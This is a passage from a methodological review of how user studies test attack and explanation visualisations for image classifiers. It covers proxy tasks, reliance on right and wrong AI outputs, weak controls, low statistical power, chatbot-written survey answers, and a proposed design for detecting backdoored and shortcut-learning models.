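Attack visualisations could easily shift this threshold. Someone who has watched a classifier fail may become more suspicious of every classifier. This would look like a gain in skill if an experiment included only faulty models, but would show up as false alarms if it also included clean ones. Adebayo and colleagues saw a similar pattern when influential training images lowered people's ratings of the sound model as well as the faulty one. Sun and colleagues included clean models too, but reported only overall accuracy, so their 68% for ordinary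 adversarial images could reflect missed backdoors, false alarms or both.

### Ratings against performance

Many evaluations of attack tools rely on what users say about the tools. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared users' ratings with their performance. Participants saw photographs of meals, and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time decided whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients that the AI had recognised.

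In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision from its explanation, a form of forward simulation. Buçinca and colleagues call this a proxy task because it stands in for the decisions people would make with a real system. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Sixty-five had the AI's recommendation and explanations, and the rest had no explanation or no AI.

| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
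|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: average trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Real decisions: average trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Real decisions: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real decisions: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Which explanation people trusted more depended on the task. In the proxy task, 62% preferred the AI that showed similar meals. In the real task, 63% preferred the one that listed ingredients, even though people caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with it. The differences in trust are small, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

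Ratings of understanding also failed to reflect the 15-point difference in accuracy when the AI was wrong, as people making real decisions reported similar understanding with both explanations. The difference is also hard to see in overall accuracy. Since the AI was wrong only a quarter of the time, the figures in the table imply totals of about 74% and 73%, compared with 75% for accepting every recommendation.

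Results on the proxy task did not predict which explanation would help people catch errors, which is a good reason not to use forward simulation in place of testing decisions. Forward simulation can still show whether people know what a model will do, but someone may predict an output correctly without knowing whether it is right. The task here also differed from Colin and colleagues' version, in which people had to apply what they had learned to new images without a map.

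Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people, mostly graduate students, to think aloud while making real decisions. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking made them pay more attention to the explanations. The group was small and came from a different population, so this is only a possibility. It matters for the expert sessions on AdvEx and neuron vulnerability, where people also commented aloud, because experts working silently might engage with the displays much less.

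### Reliance on right and wrong outputs

Reliance is how people use a model's outputs, regardless of how much they say they trust it. It is appropriate when they follow the right outputs and reject the wrong ones, so researchers need to score the two cases separately. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats this as another signal detection problem, measuring how well people distinguish good advice from bad separately from their general willingness to accept it. Greater willingness can improve accuracy when the AI is better than the person, even if the person can't spot its errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) adds that two forms of AI assistance can produce equal accuracy but have different effects on people's threshold for accepting evidence.

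Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, scored the two cases separately. They studied language-model explanations and other aids, not attack displays. In one experiment, 100 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel from eight options. Four groups of 20 saw an AI's answer, alone or with a written explanation, a heatmap or the probability the AI assigned to each option. The AI was wrong on four of the ten puzzles.

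The main measure of interest here is error recovery, which is how often people answered correctly when the AI was wrong. They did so in 13 of 80 cases (16.2%) with written explanations and 30 of 80 (37.5%) with probabilities. The difference across the four groups fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (H(3) = 7.59, p = .055), so the paper reports the advantage of probabilities as descriptive only. None of the aids, including the heatmaps, significantly improved overall accuracy compared with showing the AI's answer alone.

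This result does not show that the aids were equally good. Cohen and colleagues had not calculated beforehand how many people they needed, and with groups of 20 they could have missed a large real difference. The 21-point gap is not firm evidence that probabilities work better either, since it compares the highest of four groups with the lowest. The groups also saw mistakes made by different AIs. The written explanations accompanied answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles. The researchers also selected the ten puzzles separately for each condition, so the wrong answers may have been easier to reject in some groups than in others.

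Error recovery also combines two abilities, because a person has to reject the AI's answer and then find the right one. With eight options, someone who rejects every wrong AI answer and guesses among the other seven options will recover from only 14% of errors. The probabilities could help people find the right answer by showing the AI's second choice. In Buçinca and colleagues' yes-or-no task, rejecting a wrong answer was enough to be right. Researchers who want to know whether people spot errors should therefore also report how often people reject the AI's wrong answers, whatever they answer instead.

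The same caution applies to Cohen and colleagues' experiment with 80 students and questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Error recovery was highest with written explanations, at 47.5%, but students who rejected the wrong answer and guessed among the other three options would be right 33% of the time. The paper also reports the same test statistic, H(3) = 22.30, for both accuracy and error recovery. Different measures rarely give identical values, so one of them may be a copying error.

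A smaller experiment had 27 students answer visual puzzles, then showed them the AI's answer, and then an explanation. It covered 206 cases in which the student's initial answer differed from the AI's. The explanations made little difference once students knew the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong, students were right 34% of the time after seeing its answer and 34% after seeing an explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy went from 65% to 62%. Students' confidence mattered more than the explanations. They adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 36% when they were most confident.

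Results on reliance can also depend on the type of data. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes experiments by Chen and colleagues that measured people's accuracy on new cases with no AI, with saliency explanations or with similar examples. People were most accurate with examples for both tabular data and text. With saliency explanations, they were less accurate than with no AI on the tabular data but more accurate on the text.

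None of the studies of attack visualisations described above measured reliance in this way. Nguyen and colleagues came closest by asking people to accept or reject a classifier's labels, but they showed participants saliency maps and example photographs rather than attacks. An equivalent test would have one group explore attacks on a classifier while another spent the same time looking at its ordinary results. Both groups would then accept or reject the classifier's labels for new photographs, and the researchers would count separately how often each group accepted right labels and rejected wrong ones.

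## Recurring faults in study design and analysis

Many of the faults in studies of attack visualisations are also common in other research on tools for understanding models. Most of these faults make a tool look more useful than it is, but small samples and careless answers can hide a real benefit.

### How often researchers test their tools on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, identified 18,254 papers on explaining AI systems and found that 128 of them, or 0.7%, tested their methods on people. The true share is probably a good deal higher, because they searched titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment", but not for "user study". Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, found 97 papers with user studies in five years of only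 nine conferences. Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold undercount would raise their figure only to 7%, and they cite a review of 300 papers in which one in five had tested with users.

Studies that do involve people often rely on their opinions. *A Survey of Human-Centered Evaluations in Human-Centered Machine Learning* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 71 evaluations, including those of AEVis and of Ma and colleagues' data-poisoning tool. The median evaluation had six participants, and 65% collected only qualitative feedback, such as interviews and comments. Opinions are a poor substitute for tests of what people know. Rong and colleagues conclude that explanations make people feel they understand a model better, but have mixed effects on how well they do when tested. Of the 22 papers they list that measured self-rated understanding, only nine also tested actual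 understanding.

In *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman examined 52 papers on visual tools for machine learning, including AEVis, CNN Explainer and GAN Lab. All 52 used case studies or usage scenarios as evidence, and eight also measured users' performance.

Practice has changed little since. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026) found user studies in 25 of 48 papers, with a median of 12 participants. *Complex Cognition* (2026), an analysis of 230 papers on visual analytics, calls evaluation "often the weakest link" because case studies and interviews are still more common than experiments. *XALIGN* (2026), which is meant to help people judge the reliability of models that use weather data, reports one interview with each of three experts and rightly describes the results as initial feedback.

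### Weak comparisons and bundled tools

Without a control condition, researchers can mistake improvement that would have happened anyway for an effect of the tool, as may have happened with the AdvEx quiz. A weak control is harder to notice than a missing one. Suh and colleagues found studies that asked people to choose between a new explanation and one with grammatical errors or flawed logic, a comparison that almost any explanation would win.

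Readers can check whether the control group had the information and time needed to do the task. In Sun and colleagues' backdoor study, the saliency group lacked the information. The best control is usually whatever people would use if the new tool did not exist, but this can be hard to arrange. Sperrle and colleagues describe ATMSeer, a tool for controlling automated model building, whose developers could find only drastically inferior rivals. In such cases, developers can use a version of their own tool with one part removed as the control.

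When a tool bundles several aids, researchers can also remove one at a time to find out what each contributes. *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models* (Panavas, Crnovrsanin and colleagues, 2025) presents SetMLVis, a tool for comparing object detectors, which are programs that find and label objects in pictures. Its main display is a chart in which each bar shows the number of detections shared by a particular combination of models. Panavas and colleagues compared SetMLVis with FiftyOne, a respected program with a similar layout but no such chart, to get a better idea of what the chart contributed.

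However, SetMLVis also has a query panel, which lets users find, for example, every detection that models 1 and 3 made and model 2 did not. The researchers watched participants work and report that nearly all of them relied mainly on this panel. One participant remarked, "I didn't really need the big chart", and another complained that FiftyOne had no way to make such queries. Much of SetMLVis's advantage may therefore have come from the panel. To measure how much the chart added, the study would have needed a version with the panel but no chart.

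Researchers can also mistake differences between participants for differences between displays. *Model Literacy* (2026) argues that viewers may misread a display because they don't know how the model calculates what is shown, and that researchers may then blame the design. A short test of that knowledge before the session would let researchers balance the groups and check whether a display helps only people who already understand the model.

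### Hand-picked cases and tasks that suit the tool

According to Subramonyam and Hullman, authors usually support a tool with one to three successful examples. These show that the tool can help, but not how often it does. If an attack visualisation gives a convincing explanation for one image in ten, developers who look through 30 images will find about three good cases. That is enough for a paper, and readers won't see the other 27 images.

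Readers should be wary when a paper doesn't say how its authors chose the examples. Subramonyam and Hullman mention only one exception, a paper whose authors said they had explored many possible uses before choosing which to report. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing examples at random, or at least by stating how many they examined and what happened in those they left out.

Tasks can favour a tool in the same way. One task in the SetMLVis study was to find which two of four models had the most detections in common. SetMLVis matches detections automatically, whereas people using FiftyOne had to compare them by eye across six images with about 40 detections each. Nobody completed the task with FiftyOne in the five minutes allowed. The researchers chose that limit because pilot sessions suggested it was reasonable for at least one of the two programs.

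Four of the five tasks involved comparing models, which SetMLVis was made for. Many participants thought FiftyOne was better for exploring a single model. The study is therefore evidence about which program is better for comparing models, not which is better overall. A study of an attack visualisation would have the same bias if developers designed the tool to find patches and then tested it only on planted patches.

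The simplest way to spot this fault is to compare the tasks with the tool's features. If they match one for one, the tool had an easy test. People outside the development team could write the tasks, including some that should favour the rival tool, and score the answers. In the SetMLVis study, two of the paper's authors decided which answers were correct, and they had some room for judgement because each task had many possible answers. Scorers should not know which tool a participant used.

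### Eight participants and statistical power

Eight graduate students did all five tasks with both programs. The table shows how many of them succeeded.

| Task | FiftyOne | SetMLVis |
|---|---|---|
| Find the two models with the most detections in common | 0 | 3 |
| Find a car that exactly two models detect | 7 | 8 |
| Find errors that only one model makes | 7 | 8 |
| Find a pattern in one model's false detections | 4 | 8 |
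| Find objects that all four models get wrong | 8 | 8 |
| Total correct, out of 40 | 26 | 35 |

Panavas and colleagues report p = 0.004 for the difference in accuracy. Their test, McNemar's, uses only cases where a person succeeded at a task with one program and failed with the other. The published figures imply nine such cases, all in favour of SetMLVis. If each case were equally likely to favour either program, the probability that all nine would favour the same one would be 2 × (1/2)⁹, or about 0.004.

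This calculation treats the nine cases as independent, but seven of them come from two tasks, and several may come from the same person. The backdoor study has the same clustering problem, because each person made 50 judgements. A safer analysis would count people rather than cases. Four people improved on the false-detection task, so at least four did better with SetMLVis overall, and nobody did worse. The published totals are consistent with exactly four people doing better, which gives p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, and with all eight doing better, which gives p of about 0.008.

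The workload results have a similar problem. Panavas and colleagues planned to average each person's ratings into one score per program and compare the eight pairs of scores. The reported test statistic is W = 1279, but with eight pairs it can't exceed 36, the sum of the ranks from 1 to 8. The test must have used at least 51 pairs, so it counted the same people several times. They had registered their analysis in advance, but that does not guarantee that the analysis is right.

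In one study, the researchers recruited eight people, partly because sessions took two hours and similar studies had been small. They also cite an "initial (though incorrect)" power analysis that suggested they needed only five. A corrected analysis called for more than eight.

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. For a comparison of two separate groups, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

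n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

Here δ is the true difference between the groups' averages, and σ is the standard deviation of people's scores within a group. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. If a display raises accuracy by 10 percentage points and σ is 15 points, n is about 36. Halving the gain to 5 points quadruples n to about 141.

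A within-person design like that of the SetMLVis study needs fewer people, but five is still very few. A paired t-test with five people has 80% power only if the average gain is about 1.7 times the standard deviation of individual gains. With eight people, the average gain must be about 1.2 times the standard deviation, which is still well above the usual threshold for a large effect.

Low power also exaggerates the effects that do reach significance. Suppose researchers split 12 people, the median in the 2026 review, into two groups of six, the true gain is 10 points, and scores have a spread of 15 points. The researchers have only about an 18% chance of detecting the gain. The observed gain has to exceed about 19 points to be significant, so any gain they detect will be nearly double the true one. Because a small study can only produce significant results when the differences look substantial,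 it is not very reassuring that Panavas and colleagues report substantial differences despite having too few participants. A larger study might well confirm that SetMLVis helps, but by less.

### Who takes part and whose answers count

The experts who tested AEVis had worked with its authors on an attack. Such ties are common. Subramonyam and Hullman found several papers in which the same experts advised on a tool's design and then helped evaluate it. In three papers, the authors were among the experts consulted about what the tool should do. Suh and colleagues report that many papers do not disclose participants' relationship to the authors, and that 13 of the 128 papers with human tests do not give the number of participants.

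Participants who are friends or collaborators of a tool's builders may want it to succeed, and may already know what the builders hope to find. Both are likely to make the results more favourable. Readers can look for such ties by comparing the description of the participants with the author list and acknowledgements. The best remedy is for a separate team to recruit the participants and run the sessions without saying who built which tool.

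Excluding participants can bias a result. Suppose two groups of ten have the same true average and their scores have a standard deviation of 15 points. If the researchers drop the two lowest scorers from the group with the tool, that group's average rises by about 5 points. This can happen unintentionally. A researcher might exclude people who "did not understand the interface", which sounds sensible but removes the people the tool failed to help. The control group has no interface to misunderstand, so its low scorers stay in the analysis.

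Researchers should choose their rules for excluding participants before seeing any results, and base them only on information that the tool cannot have affected. The AdvEx study (You et al.) handled this fairly well, basing its exclusions on the first quiz and reporting the results with and without them. Warning signs include different exclusion rates in the two groups and an exclusion rule first mentioned alongside the results.

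### Many people but few models

Recruiting more people does not make up for testing too few models or faults. In Casper and colleagues' survey, the small number of triggers was the main limit on comparing feature-level with pixel-level patches, and no number of extra participants would have changed that. Using 100 triggers instead of 12 would have cut the uncertainty from this source to about a third.

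A study that collects many answers about only a few models can produce a result that looks very precise but applies only to those models. The result may favour the explanation tool or count against it, depending on which models the researchers happened to choose. Readers should look for the number of separately trained models and separate model faults, which papers often report less prominently than the number of participants or answers. Researchers can give different participants different models, so a study can cover many models without anyone having to judge them all.

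### Answers written by language models

Some participants in online studies now have a chatbot answer for them. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) examined seven survey studies and found a significantly higher share of AI-generated answers in those conducted after 2022.

The problem is much worse on some platforms than on others. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) paid 250 people in July and August 2025 to fill in surveys about drones and privacy. They recorded keystrokes and flagged anyone who repeatedly pasted text from elsewhere or admitted using AI. In the basic five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific, a recruitment platform popular with researchers, and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The second figure may include people who falsely reported using AI because they clicked answers at random, but their answers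 would be no more useful.

Common safeguards worked poorly. Participants flagged for suspected AI use took longer than the others, so excluding people who finished quickly would not have caught them. When Xu and Malkin asked people on Prolific not to use AI, the number flagged fell from four in 50 to none, too small a change to distinguish from chance. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce AI use, but 29% of the responses were then useless, such as "yes" to an open question. A multiple-choice comprehension question was more informative: 67% of the flagged participants answered it correctly, compared with 91% of the others.

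Fully automated respondents are a separate threat. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that could complete surveys and pass standard quality checks. The number of such programs taking part in real studies is disputed. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection software. Westwood objected that the company had a financial stake in the outcome and that outsiders could not check the software.

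Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate the danger and confuse different risks. One member of the group works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The risks do differ, which may help explain the two very different figures for Mechanical Turk. Xu and Malkin looked for people who pasted in a chatbot's text, while the study that Prolific funded looked for surveys that a program had completed. The problem could still grow on Prolific, despite both low estimates. Xu and Malkin found no one using an AI agent that operates a web browser, but they collected their data before such agents were widely available.

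In a study of visual explanations, the bias from chatbot-generated answers depends on whether the chatbot can process the images. If a share q of the answers comes from software that does not use the display, a true gain of 10 points shrinks to 10 × (1 − q), which is 9.2 points when q is 8% and 1.6 points when q is 84%. If the chatbot can process the images, the bias is harder to predict because the experiment partly measures how well the chatbot interprets them. Participants can easily give a chatbot a survey question that shows ten pictures and asks what they resemble.

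The large experiments by Colin, Nguyen and their colleagues date from 2021, before ChatGPT's release, so participants' use of chatbots is no reason to doubt them. Anyone repeating them now should record pasting and keystrokes, include open questions that chatbots tend to answer differently from people, and avoid Mechanical Turk. Giving the task to a current chatbot and publishing its score would also help readers see how undetected use might affect the results. Supervised sessions are safer for small studies.

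### A better experiment

Sun and colleagues' saliency comparison confounded the images people saw with their freedom to test inputs. A better experiment would separate the two by randomly assigning each participant to one of four groups. Two groups would see attack images and two would see the same number of ordinary photographs. In each pair, one group could alter images and watch the model's answers change, and the other could not. Everyone would get the same written instructions and the same amount of time.

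Suppose the four groups judged this percentage of models correctly:

| | Cannot test inputs | Can test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 55 | 65 |
| Attack images | 60 | 80 |

A study that compared the full tool with nothing would include only the 55 and the 80, and would report a gain of 25 points. Comparing all four groups shows that attack images add 5 points for people who cannot test inputs and 15 for people who can. The 10-point difference between these gains is called the interaction. It would mean that attack images are mainly useful as a source of ideas to test.

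The models should include both clean and faulty ones, and the faults should include natural as well as planted ones. For example, researchers could use 40 clean models, another 20 with planted triggers, and 20 more that learned a misleading shortcut in ordinary training, such as relying on snow to recognize huskies. Before the study, they would use software to add or remove each suspected feature and count how often the model's answer changed, much as Adebayo and colleagues did. The clean models would need similar checks for accidental weaknesses.

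Each participant would judge 16 of these models: eight clean, four with planted faults and four with natural ones. For each model they marked as faulty, they would write down what they thought caused the errors, and the researchers would test that explanation on new images. The researchers should report hits and false alarms separately. They should also separate the results for planted and natural faults, because a tool that exposes only planted triggers may be of little use to someone checking an honestly trained model.

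If each participant makes 16 judgements, a standard deviation of 15 points in accuracy is a reasonable guess. At 70% accuracy, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points, and differences in skill with a standard deviation of 10 points would raise the total to about 15. A simple comparison between two of the groups would then need about 36 people per group to have 80% power to detect a 10-point gain, or 144 people across all four groups.

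Detecting the interaction requires more participants than detecting a difference between two averages, because the interaction is a difference between two differences and combines the random error of four averages. An interaction of 10 points needs about 71 people per group, or 284 in total, and one of 5 points needs more than 1,100 in total. These figures ignore the variation between models, so researchers should run a pilot and use its results to simulate the full experiment before choosing a sample size.

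Researchers should also register their plan before collecting the main data, specifying the main outcome, the number of participants, the exclusion rules and the exact statistical model. The model should allow accuracy to vary between people and between classifiers. Running the analysis on simulated data first would catch mistakes like those in the SetMLVis study, because the output would show how many independent participants the test assumed.

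Few teams could recruit 284 specialists. A team with access to a few dozen could stop testing for the interaction, let everyone test inputs, and have each person judge 16 models with attack images and 16 others with ordinary photographs, in random order. About 23 people would then be enough to detect a 10-point gain, if everyone benefited about equally.
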